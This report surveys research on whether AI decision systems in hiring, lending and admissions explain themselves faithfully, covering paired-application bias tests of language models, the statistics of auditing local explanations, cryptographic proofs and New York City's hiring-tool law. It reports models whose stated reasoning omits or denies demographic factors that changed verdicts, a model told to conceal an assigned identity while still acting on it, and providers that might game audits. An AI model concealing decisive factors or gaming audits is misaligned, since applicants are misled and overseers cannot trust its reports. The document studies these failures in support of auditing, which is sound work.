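| Loans | Minority ethnicity | 2 of 7 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Good English | 3 of 7 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3–4.4 |
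| University | Female applicant | 3 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 |
| University | Minority ethnicity | 4 of 7 | 2.6–5.8 |

The religion result comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair, the two applications differed only in a sentence about religion, but the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and said his creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. The search dropped religion for the other six models because they cited it too often.

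In one loan application, a janitor gave his annual income as $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income suspicious for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan.

Models often cited the factors that affected their decisions. When the researchers tested good English in the hiring task, it raised acceptance by 21.5 points. The model cited it in 79% of its answers, so the researchers did not count it as unverbalised. Grok's answers cited race unusually often, with one race-related factor appearing in 67.5% of those about university applicants, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

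Training a model to reason at length did not obviously reduce the number of unverbalised biases. In the loan task, QwQ-32B and an ordinary model built on the same base each had three, though the two sets differed.

### Newer models

All seven models date from 2025, and no published study appears to have repeated the full search on later ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released up to April 2026, but only on hiring decisions. Each model received 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name.

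The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points. No other model significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction for 14 models. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

Gao and colleagues allowed only one-word answers, so there was no reasoning to check. But their data show that a model can treat groups alike and still be capable of misleading individuals. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only the White-sounding name in 871 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 904. These nearly equal counts together make up 7% of all pairs. The researchers used a setting meant to make each answer repeatable. If it worked, the name changed the verdict in all 1,775 of those pairs, and an explanation that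 cited only qualifications would have been incomplete each time. McNemar's test cannot detect this because it measures only whether one direction is more common than the other.

Other recent tests have found little bias or produced conflicting results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, changed only names in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were hints of a small, consistent advantage when models rated candidates, but the study could not reliably detect planted biases of that size. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests models that take actions in the same three fields, found significant effects in four of 34 comparisons after correction. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten testing tools to ten leading models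 and found that the tools mostly ranked the models differently for bias.

These results make it risky to assume that a current model has the biases found in 2025, but they are weaker evidence that its explanations have improved. GPT-5.2's explanation still left out the sex of the people at risk in the driving dilemma described earlier.

### Are the effects real?

An effect of three percentage points is small for any one applicant, but in 1,000 applications it means about 30 more acceptances for one version than for the other. Arcuschin and colleagues report that a third of their 52 findings have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which seems to contradict the claim that they are significant. This is probably because they calculated the intervals with a method for two separate groups of applicants, which ignores the pairing. On the invented data about voluntary work, that method gives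 an interval from −1.5 to 6.0 points, while a method that uses the pairing gives one from 0.9 to 3.6.

The applications are a more serious limitation. Software generated the loan and university applications, and some are odd, such as one from a janitor with a six-figure salary. Some real applicants also have unusual combinations of facts, but a model may not treat them as it treats typical applicants. The hiring task used more realistic résumés but only one job description, so its results may not extend to hiring nurses or chief executives.

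Some edits also change more than the factor they are supposed to test. The automatic check removed 42% of the proposed factors for this reason. One edit meant to lengthen résumés also added accomplishments, and one meant to change a college's prestige replaced a bachelor's degree with a lower qualification. Subtler problems can get past this check. When the researchers compared languages on 200 pairs per model, fluent Spanish had a larger effect than French or German in all four models. This suggests the models were responding partly to ethnicity rather than language skill, though none of these effects remained statistically significant after correction.

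Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, measured how much such a mixture can matter. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, changing names, titles and pronouns as well as stereotyped descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic". Five mostly older models estimated salaries 1–3% higher for the male versions. When the researchers separated the two kinds of edit, names, titles and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap where their effect was detectable, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. A study that made both edits at once and attributed the whole gap to the name would have overstated the name's effect. The salary gap also favours men, whereas the hiring results above favour women, so a model that prefers women for interviews might still suggest paying them less.

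### What the citation rate can hide

Two of the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand, and the judge that reads the reasoning agreed with them on 84. In most of the disagreements, the judge found a citation and the researchers didn't, so its errors tend to hide unverbalised biases rather than invent them. In a separate test, the researchers instructed a model to apply 40 biases secretly and 40 openly. The search found 34 of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. It missed the other six because the judge wrongly marked them as cited.

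The exact threshold does not matter much, because models tended to cite a factor either rarely or most of the time. Only 8% of the citation rates in flipped pairs fell between 20% and 40%. But a single threshold is a poor guide to what individual letters include. If a model cites a factor in 79% of its answers, the search treats the factor as openly stated, but an applicant may still receive one of the 21% of explanations that leave it out.

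The definition also counts a denial as a citation. If an applicant's religion changed the verdict but the model writes that religion "is not a factor", the explanation is false, which is worse than leaving religion out, yet the search would record religion as verbalised. This is a practical concern because Grok sometimes wrote that demographic details were irrelevant to a loan decision.

**Chance can also make accurate explanations look incomplete.** Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version once, with a setting that lets answers vary, so some verdicts would have flipped even between identical applications. In the invented data, the 30 flips against voluntary work might all be due to chance. Chance would then produce about 30 flips in the other direction too, so voluntary work would account for only 30 of the 90 flips. If the model cited voluntary work in exactly those 30 cases, its citation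 rate would be 33%, barely above the threshold.

The published figures for religion imply about 350 flipped pairs, split roughly 220 to 130. Religion may therefore have decided as few as 90 of them, so even a completely candid model might have cited it in only about 26%. Claude cited it in 12.4%, which is still too low, but by much less than it first appears. The evidence that Claude left out ethnicity in loan decisions is stronger. Those figures imply about 150 flipped pairs, split roughly 120 to 30, so ethnicity probably decided at least 60% of them, but Claude cited it in 1.7%. Chance must also have caused some of the flips among Karvonen and Marks's 63 résumés, but it would hardly explain why Claude never mentioned race or gender.

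### Omission and deceit

A model that leaves out a factor may not have meant to conceal it. A short explanation omits most of what affected the verdict, and the model may be unable to report some of it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tested this by planting hints in questions and sampling the reasoning many times. When a hint was attributed to a professor, the chance that a small Gemma model would mention it at least once rose to almost 90% within 16 attempts, so those omissions looked more like incomplete accounts than false ones. For two other kinds of hint, further attempts made little difference.

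Deliberate concealment can look like an innocent omission. Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer political questions as a Democrat or a Republican. It mentioned the assigned identity in 18–89% of cases, depending on which one it had. When they also told it to hide the identity, it never mentioned it, but the identity affected its answers at least as much. The researchers knew about the concealment because they had asked for it, but a tester who saw only the answers and the reasoning could not have told whether the omission was deliberate.

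The distinction between omission and concealment matters little to the applicant, who receives only one explanation from the employer. That explanation is incomplete if it leaves out a factor that changed the verdict, whatever the cause. The distinction matters more to whoever has to fix the system, because asking for a fuller account might correct an omission but not concealment.

### Testing a live system

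The published results cover particular models with particular prompts. To learn about its own system, a firm would have to test it with the prompt, job adverts, model version and settings it actually uses. The gaps Karvonen and Marks found appeared and disappeared with small changes to the prompt, so even if the model's developer tested it and found no gap, the firm's system could still have one.

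The firm could use past applications instead of invented ones, subject to privacy law. It would have to keep the edited copies out of the live queue so that recruiters don't invite fictitious applicants. If the system removes names before the model reads a résumé, the firm should edit the details that remain, such as colleges, clubs and languages.

Many systems rank candidates rather than accept or reject them. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a paired-résumé test for these systems, designed at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup. The test measures how much an edit to a résumé changes the candidate's score and rank, and whether the candidate stays on the shortlist. McNemar's test still works for the shortlist, because a candidate is either on it or not. Scores need a different paired test, such as the Wilcoxon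 signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of each change.

The firm should also run unedited applications several times to measure how often verdicts flip by chance. When an edit flips a verdict, rerunning both versions would show whether the difference persists. Without these repeat runs, the firm could not tell how often the stated reasoning left out a factor that had changed the verdict.

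The judge should read the text that applicants receive, because a recruiter who shortens the model's reasoning to two sentences may cut a factor the model cited. The firm should record explanations that omit a factor separately from those that deny it was used, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions. Yashwant and colleagues recommend that one model write the test résumés and a model from a different family score them, because a model may give higher scores to writing in its own style.

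The test needs repeating whenever the firm changes the model, the prompt or the ranking software. Cost is unlikely to prevent that. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that testing 100 factors on 1,000 applications would cost about $80–200 to prepare and $10–350 to run on one model. Staff time to decide which factors are legitimate would probably cost more. Knowing Spanish, for example, may be a good reason to hire a teacher in Texas but irrelevant for a programmer.

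If the firm finds that names affect its verdicts, adding "your name" to the rejection email would make the explanation more accurate but leave the discrimination in place. To stop the discrimination, the firm has to change how the system decides. Telling the model not to discriminate did not work reliably in Karvonen and Marks's experiments, and their adjustment to the model's internals requires access that firms renting a commercial model do not normally have. Such a firm would have to change the prompt, remove more information from the résumés or switch models, then run the pairs again.

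## How many explanations an auditor must collect to catch a false one

Rejected job applicants can't test a firm's hiring model on any number of edited résumés, as the firm can. They have only the decisions and reasons the firm sent them, but they can pool these and look for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many cases such a pool would need to detect invented explanations. In their analysis, the auditor, who may be a regulator or a group of users, has a random sample of real cases with the decision and explanation for each, but can't choose the cases or see the model.

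### Rules that a decision can contradict

Pooling helps only if one person's explanation implies something about other people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore define a *local explanation* as a simple rule that should hold in a region around one case. For example, a hypothetical lender might tell an applicant that it refuses everyone who earns under £25,000 and has been in their job for less than two years. The region contains everyone who fits that description. If another member of the pool earns £22,000, started her job a year ago and got a loan, the explanation is false.

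The Anchors method produces rules of this kind. LIME roughly fits the definition too, although it leaves the edges of the region vague. Shapley values don't fit, because they don't specify a region. A refusal letter that cites only "length of employment" doesn't specify one either, so the reader can't tell which other applicants the lender would refuse.

Some rules allow exceptions. If a rule claims to be right for 90% of the people in its region, one approved applicant does not refute it, so the auditor has to estimate how often it is wrong:

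loss(x) = P( the rule for x gets the decision on x′ wrong | x′ is in the region for x )

Here x is the person who received the explanation and x′ is someone else drawn at random from the same population. The auditor chooses a tolerance γ, such as 10%, and tries to estimate the share of people whose explanations are wrong at least that often:

L(γ) = P( loss(x) ≥ γ )

### Locality

Only people inside a region can test its rule. *Locality*, written λ, is the share of all cases that falls in the region. (If the regions differ in size, λ refers to the smallest.)

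Suppose a model uses d features, all independent and evenly spread, and a region covers half the range of each. Each feature halves the share of people in the region, so λ = 1 ÷ 2^d. The last column below assumes the auditor wants 185 people in the region. That is enough to estimate the rule's error rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error.

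| Features | Share of cases in the region | Cases needed, on average, to get 185 in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 5,920 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 189,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 194 million |
| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 199 billion |

The width of the region matters as much as the number of features. A region that covers 90% of the range of each of 30 features contains about 4% of cases. A rule that restricts only three features, each to half its range, covers one case in eight, however many features the model has. A formula that applies to everyone has a locality of 1, which is why the expert in CK's case could propose testing D&B's formula on as few as 25 other people's scores.

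Finding one contradiction in the pool is easier than checking a particular person's explanation, because the auditor can compare each explanation with every other person's decision. A pool of n people allows n × (n − 1) comparisons, and each has a chance λ of involving someone in the right region. With 30 features, about 33,000 people would give one usable comparison on average. If the rules were wrong half the time, about 46,000 people would give one contradiction on average.

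That would be enough to expose a provider that claims its rules have no exceptions. It would not show how many other explanations were false, and it would probably not help a customer who doubted her own explanation. She would need another person from her region, which contains only one person in a billion.

### The upper and lower bounds

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's bounds concern the harder task of estimating L(γ). They count an estimate A as accurate if

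L(γ(1 + ε₁)) − ε₂ ≤ A ≤ L(γ(1 − ε₁)) + ε₂

The first tolerance, ε₁, sets a margin around the threshold γ within which the auditor may classify a rule either way. The second, ε₂, is the error allowed in the estimated share. If γ is 10% and both tolerances are 0.01, the margin covers error rates between 9.9% and 10.1%, and the estimated share may be off by one percentage point.

The upper bound gives a number of cases that is always enough for one simple method. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

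n ≈ 1 ÷ ε₂² + 1 ÷ (λ × γ² × ε₁²)

The method splits the cases into two groups and uses the second to test the explanations in the first. For each explanation, the auditor finds the cases in the second group that fall in its region and counts how often their decisions break the rule. The estimate is the share of tested explanations with an error rate above γ. The first term is the number of explanations to test. The second term is the size of the second group, since each region needs about 1 ÷ (γε₁)² cases and only a share λ of cases falls there. The omitted factors include the chance of failure that the auditor will accept.

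The lower bound applies to every possible method. Whatever the auditor does, there is some model, with explanations of locality λ, for which the estimate is inaccurate at least a third of the time if the number of cases is no more than

n = c₀ ÷ ( ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

Here ε is the larger of the two tolerances. Both tolerances must be below 1/48, and γ must be below 1/3. The proof also assumes that λ is smaller than ε₂². In the proof, c₀ is 1/2,592 and c₁ is 8. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so halving the size of the regions nearly doubles the bound.

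The proof describes two situations that the auditor cannot tell apart. In a simple version, a lender sorts its applicants into many small boxes and tells each applicant that it approves everyone in their box. In situation A, this rule is wrong for 20% of people in every box. In situation B, it is wrong for 40% of people in half the boxes and for nobody in the rest. With γ at 30%, no explanation fails in A and half fail in B. But an auditor who sees one case from each box will find in both situations that about 20% of decisions break the rule.

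Two cases per box would reveal the difference, because both would break the rule in 4% of boxes in A and 8% in B. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore use a longer list of error rates for each situation, p₁ to p₂ₘ and q₁ to q₂ₘ, chosen so that

Σ pᵢᵗ = Σ qᵢᵗ for every t from 0 to 2m − 1

Each box gets an error rate at random from the list. With fewer than 2m cases from a box, the probability of any pattern of decisions depends only on these sums, so each pattern has the same probability in both situations. Yet the share of boxes with error rates above γ differs enough that no single estimate is accurate for both. If n is below the bound, the chance that any box contains more than 2m cases is at most 1 in 180.

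Both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ λ, but they are far apart. With 30 features and both tolerances at 0.01, the lower bound is about 8 million cases. The upper bound, with γ at 10%, is more than a million billion even before the missing factors are included. The lower bound also describes a worst case. No method can work for every system with fewer cases, but many systems may be easier to audit than the one in the proof, where some people receive a rule that their own decision breaks.

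Because λ depends on the smallest region, a few unusual applicants can make an audit look harder than it is. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) studied rules that predict the same decision throughout a region, like those Anchors produces. They measured the average error across the population, so rare applicants with tiny regions count for little. The number of cases needed is closely related to the size of the largest group of people in which nobody falls in anybody else's region. If the regions overlap heavily, this group is small, and an auditor can use the same few people to test many explanations. Many tiny, separate regions are still hard to audit, and Bressan and colleagues regard their result as further support for the 2024 finding.

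### Are real regions this small?

An honest provider may have to use small regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which all cases lie on three nested spheres of almost equal size in d dimensions. The model makes one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite one on the other two. The explanation for a point on the outer sphere has to use a flat boundary within a ball-shaped region, but a flat boundary can follow a curved surface only for a short distance. Either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of its region, or the region contains at most 3^(1 − d) of all cases, which is one in 69 trillion when there are 30 features.

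There is less evidence about explanations in use. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg plausibly argue that a pixel-by-pixel explanation of one photograph would apply to almost no other natural image, but they do not measure locality in deployed systems. They accept that Anchors can give auditable explanations for tables with few features. A lender with a thousand inputs could also give auditable explanations if its rules were accurate and restricted only a few of those inputs.

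### When the auditor can trust the explanations

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) showed that an explanation can sometimes reduce an audit to a single question. The auditor in the paper wants to know whether a model uses a particular feature, such as sex. She can submit any input, and the provider truthfully returns the decision and an explanation.

One question is enough for an auditor to learn the relative weights of a model that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a pass mark. Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom 2 × income + savings is at least 40, with both in thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 10 and savings of 10 scores 30. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest profile that the lender would approve, which is an income of 14 and savings of 12. The changes, 4 and 2, are in the same ratio as the weights. Age has no weight,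 so it stays the same, and the auditor learns that the model ignores it. If she saw only decisions, the number of questions she needed to learn the weights would grow with the number of features.

Other explanations save the auditor fewer questions. In the worst case, rules from Anchors give the auditor no information beyond the decision, though more typical rules cut the number of questions by over half on census data about income. For decision trees, the explanation was the path a case took through the tree. With a tree up to 15 levels deep, trained on credit-default data, the auditor needed an average of 54 questions to find that the model used sex, compared with 905 for random testing.

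These savings depend on the provider telling the truth. A trusted explanation tells the auditor something about the model that would otherwise take many questions to learn, but an untrusted one is another claim to check. Checking it can take more questions than it saves. To verify the stated accuracy of an Anchors rule to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, an auditor needs 738 cases under Hoeffding's inequality. By contrast, if sex changes the decision in at least 5% of pairs that are identical except for sex, testing about 60 random pairs would probably reveal it. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri therefore recommend ignoring the explanations if the provider is likely to lie. They add that if the provider answers every question from a substitute model, no number of questions will reveal the substitution.

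### Wider regions and rules without exceptions

A regulator could require every explanation to state its region and to cover at least 1% of past cases. An auditor would then need about 18,500 cases to get 185 in a region. But an explanation can cover a wide region and still be uninformative.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what even a correct explanation reveals about other cases. If a rule is right for 95% of its region and the model may be arbitrarily complex, the rule is consistent with any pattern of decisions for any finite sample of other people, because the model could be making exceptions for exactly those people. Collecting more such explanations does not help if their regions do not overlap.

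A rule without exceptions helps because it fixes the decision for everyone it covers. The nearest counterfactual also helps, because everyone closer to the applicant must get the same decision as she did, but the search methods in use do not guarantee finding it. Explanations also become informative if the recipient knows that the model is simple, such as a decision tree with few levels.

Günther and colleagues study what an explanation rules out with certainty and leave probable conclusions to future work. If a rule held for 180 of 185 people drawn at random from the region it covers, that would still be good evidence that it usually holds there. Their results do favour rules without exceptions, which an auditor can also refute with a single case.

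### Choosing the test cases

An auditor who can submit her own test cases can place 185 of them inside a region, even if a random sample would need 199 billion cases to include that many from it. But the test cases have to resemble the real people in the region.

The provider may also recognise the audit and tailor its answers to it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes a protocol that prevents this.

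An auditor with a limited budget must also decide which factors to check. If she checks only those an explanation mentions, a provider can keep a factor from being checked by leaving it out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) shows that reserving a small share of checks for factors chosen regardless of the explanation removes the incentive to omit factors, without increasing the budget. Experiments with five language models fitted the theory, but the models responded reliably to incentives only when the researchers stated them explicitly.

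### Access to the model

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model, but do not specify what kind. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared the value of different resources. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of the model each network could see, how many queries it had and how large it was.

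In one task, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real response to an input or its response to a different input. Across 1,500 small classifiers, seeing inside the model mattered most for this task. Queries and computing power mattered more in another task, which was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The first task concerns false decisions rather than false explanations, so it is only indirect evidence here. The auditors learned from labelled examples of honest and false answers, which a real auditor may not have.

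Even complete knowledge of the model may not be enough. Bressan and colleagues point out that the average decision in a region also depends on who is in it, so the auditor still needs data on the people the system assesses.

Access also does not settle which of several true explanations a provider should have given. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied providers that select a convenient counterfactual, the practice Langenbucher and Bauer feared, in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. So many counterfactuals are valid that even an auditor with full access to the procedure often cannot tell a deliberate selection from an ordinary one. Hinns and colleagues recommend standard, reproducible procedures rather than later detection.

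### Cryptographic proof

Pooling also leaves all the work to customers, who can rarely collect enough cases. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *ExpProof* and built a system that lets a single customer check where her explanation came from while keeping the model secret.

The provider first publishes a *cryptographic commitment*, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can do the same for the settings of the explanation method. If the provider later switches models, the new model will not match the string. With each decision and LIME explanation, the provider then sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the recipient that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) introduces the idea with the example of a citizen who can prove that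 she qualifies for an income-based benefit without revealing her income.

The proof in *ExpProof* shows that the provider ran the agreed version of LIME correctly on the committed model. LIME relies on random variations of the customer's data, so the customer and the provider both contribute to the random numbers to prevent the provider from picking convenient ones. For neural networks with two layers of 16 units, standard LIME proofs took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and were no larger than 13 kilobytes. Proofs for a lender's model with a thousand inputs would probably take much longer, and those for a language model longer still.

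The proof guarantees the explanation's origin but not its accuracy. LIME only approximates the model, and Yadav, Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot prevent a provider from training the model to produce misleading explanations. The proof also does not cover what staff do with the model's output, which is where most of the disparity at DUO arose. Someone still has to compare the explanation with decisions about other people, or run the committed model on more cases, to find out whether it holds for them.

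## New York City's hiring-tool law: what complaints did not reveal

Rejected applicants can rarely collect enough cases to tell whether an employer's software treats groups differently. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to publish figures on this. The city has relied mainly on job seekers to report employers that don't comply, but almost nobody has reported one.

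### What employers must disclose

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and published its detailed rules in the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The rules cover software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. The software counts as an *automated employment decision tool* only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law might therefore apply to only one of two employers using the same résumé scorer.

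An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has done a *bias audit* of it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, with the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. A notice in the jobs section of the employer's website is enough, so someone who applies through another site may never see the notice.

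According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. This is a general explanation of how the tool works. Unlike US credit law, which entitles rejected borrowers to reasons, Local Law 144 does not entitle candidates to know why they were rejected. It also does not forbid unequal results, so an employer whose audit shows a large gap between groups can comply by publishing the results, although other discrimination laws still apply.

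These disclosures can still help to expose a false explanation. Candidates learn from the notice that a tool is in use and can then question it, and published selection rates can contradict an employer's claim that its software selects men and women equally often. The rates can't show whether the notice lists everything the tool assesses, because the audit does not compare candidates who match on the listed qualifications.

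### The impact ratio

The audit's main figure is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal gaps that don't show up in the broader categories. In an invented example from DCWP, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". The ratio is 0.82 for women but 0.33 for Asian women. The second figure is based on only 12 people, three of whom scored above the median. In another of the agency's examples, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79.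 One more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

For a tool that scores candidates, the audit replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This measure can miss a gap among the highest scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the audit's ratio is 1. If men have 16 of the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews only those 20 people, it interviews 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

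### Pooled results

Most employers that use these tools rent them, and the rules allow one audit to combine data from several employers. In the invented example below, two employers use the same tool, and each has 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 100 (20%) | 200 (40%) | 0.50, for group A |
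| Second employer | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) | 0.67, for group B |
| Both together | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) | 1.00 |

Both employers fall well below four fifths, but the pooled audit shows no gap. Pooling can also create a gap that neither employer has if one group mostly applies to the more selective employer, just as the mix of courses created one in the invented student example.

An employer may rely on other employers' data only if it has contributed its own past data or has never used the tool. In DCWP's example, an employer with three years of records, enough for a statistically significant audit of its own, may still use a pooled audit if it contributes those records. The published summary must explain where the data came from, but the rules do not require separate figures for each employer. Someone applying to the first employer in the table could see the pooled ratio of 1 but would have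 no way of discovering that the employer's own ratio was 0.5.

Overall figures can also hide differences between jobs. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. But the ratio was 0.76 in shortlisting for full-time jobs and 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries. The paper argues that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found no discrimination. That may be a little unfair, because New York's rules cover selection at the stage where an employer uses the tool, as well as final hiring. They don't require separate figures by salary or working hours, though, so an auditor could comply fully and still miss both gaps.

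### Searching 391 employers' websites

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how much of this information a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the employers in the sample had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to warehouses or restaurants.

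Nobody knows how many of these 391 employers the law covered, so the findings don't show that 95% of them were breaking it. *Applied and Filtered* encourages that conclusion by calling them all "covered employers". An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool, or may give the tool's output too little weight for the law to apply. It may have sent notices by email, which the students would not have received because they didn't submit applications. It may also have posted its audit somewhere obscure. When the researchers emailed the employers, they learned of two audits that the students had missed.

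Some of the others may well have broken the law, for example by commissioning an audit and keeping the results private. From outside, they look the same as employers that had nothing to publish. The paper calls this "null compliance", meaning that an investigator can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many do not. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but the researchers had no power to check this.

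The published audits are probably not typical. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools treated groups similarly or that employers with worse results withheld them. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a discrimination case could cost much more, and an unfavourable audit would be evidence against the employer. An employer might reasonably decide that publishing such an audit was riskier than withholding it.

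### Two complaints in two years

DCWP told a reporter in September 2024 that it had received no complaints about the law (Columbia News Service, *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then ran the agency, told city councillors that it had still not received a significant number (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga also said that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports a total of two complaints in two years.

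The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective in a December 2025 report. State auditors tested the complaints process by phoning 311, the city's general helpline. According to RiskTemplate, operators directed only three of the 12 test calls correctly, sent eight callers to the state labour department and told one to complain to the employer.

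Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools. The figure of two therefore covers only complaints that reached the agency and that staff labelled correctly, and other people may have complained without being counted. The twelve test calls are too few to show how many complaints were misdirected, because the true share that operators direct correctly could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

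Even a perfect helpline would receive few complaints if candidates did not know they had grounds to complain. A rejected candidate usually learns only that she didn't get the job. To report a missing audit, she would have to know that the employer used a tool and that the law required an audit of it, then search for the audit and not find it. The Cornell students knew what to look for and still found the search slow and confusing.

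Suppose employers without the required audits screen 100,000 applicants. If 5% of the applicants learn that software was involved, 2% of those realise that an audit is missing, and one in ten of those phones 311, the helpline gets ten calls. If operators direct a quarter of the callers correctly, the agency receives two or three complaints. The one-quarter figure comes from the test calls, and the other numbers are invented. A city in which every employer complied might also receive two or three complaints, from people who had misunderstood the law, so a low count is almost no evidence of whether employers are complying.

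### The same 32 companies, reviewed twice

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. According to DLA Piper, the city's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

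The city has not fully investigated the 17 potential violations, and one company can account for several, so fewer than 17 companies may be in breach. Still, the difference is too large for a few borderline judgments to explain. It suggests that the agency often failed to recognise possible breaches in documents it had already examined.

The choice of companies also limits what either review could find. DCWP took the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits. Employers that used a tool but published no audit could not have been on the list. They may have committed the most basic breach, but neither review would have detected it.

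DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and said it relied mainly on complaints because it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, checks that employers renew their audits each year, and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why so few people complained, to create a process for finding breaches without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the state had identified. All three could have produced evidence about how common breaches were.

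### Inspecting employers instead

Sources disagree about whether DCWP can investigate employers without a complaint. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the agency no proactive investigatory powers. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the agency rarely uses it. The agency can at least read employers' websites, as it did in its review of the 32 companies.

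DCWP has become more assertive since those reviews. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. But DCWP does not appear to have announced any case under Local Law 144 since Levine took over.

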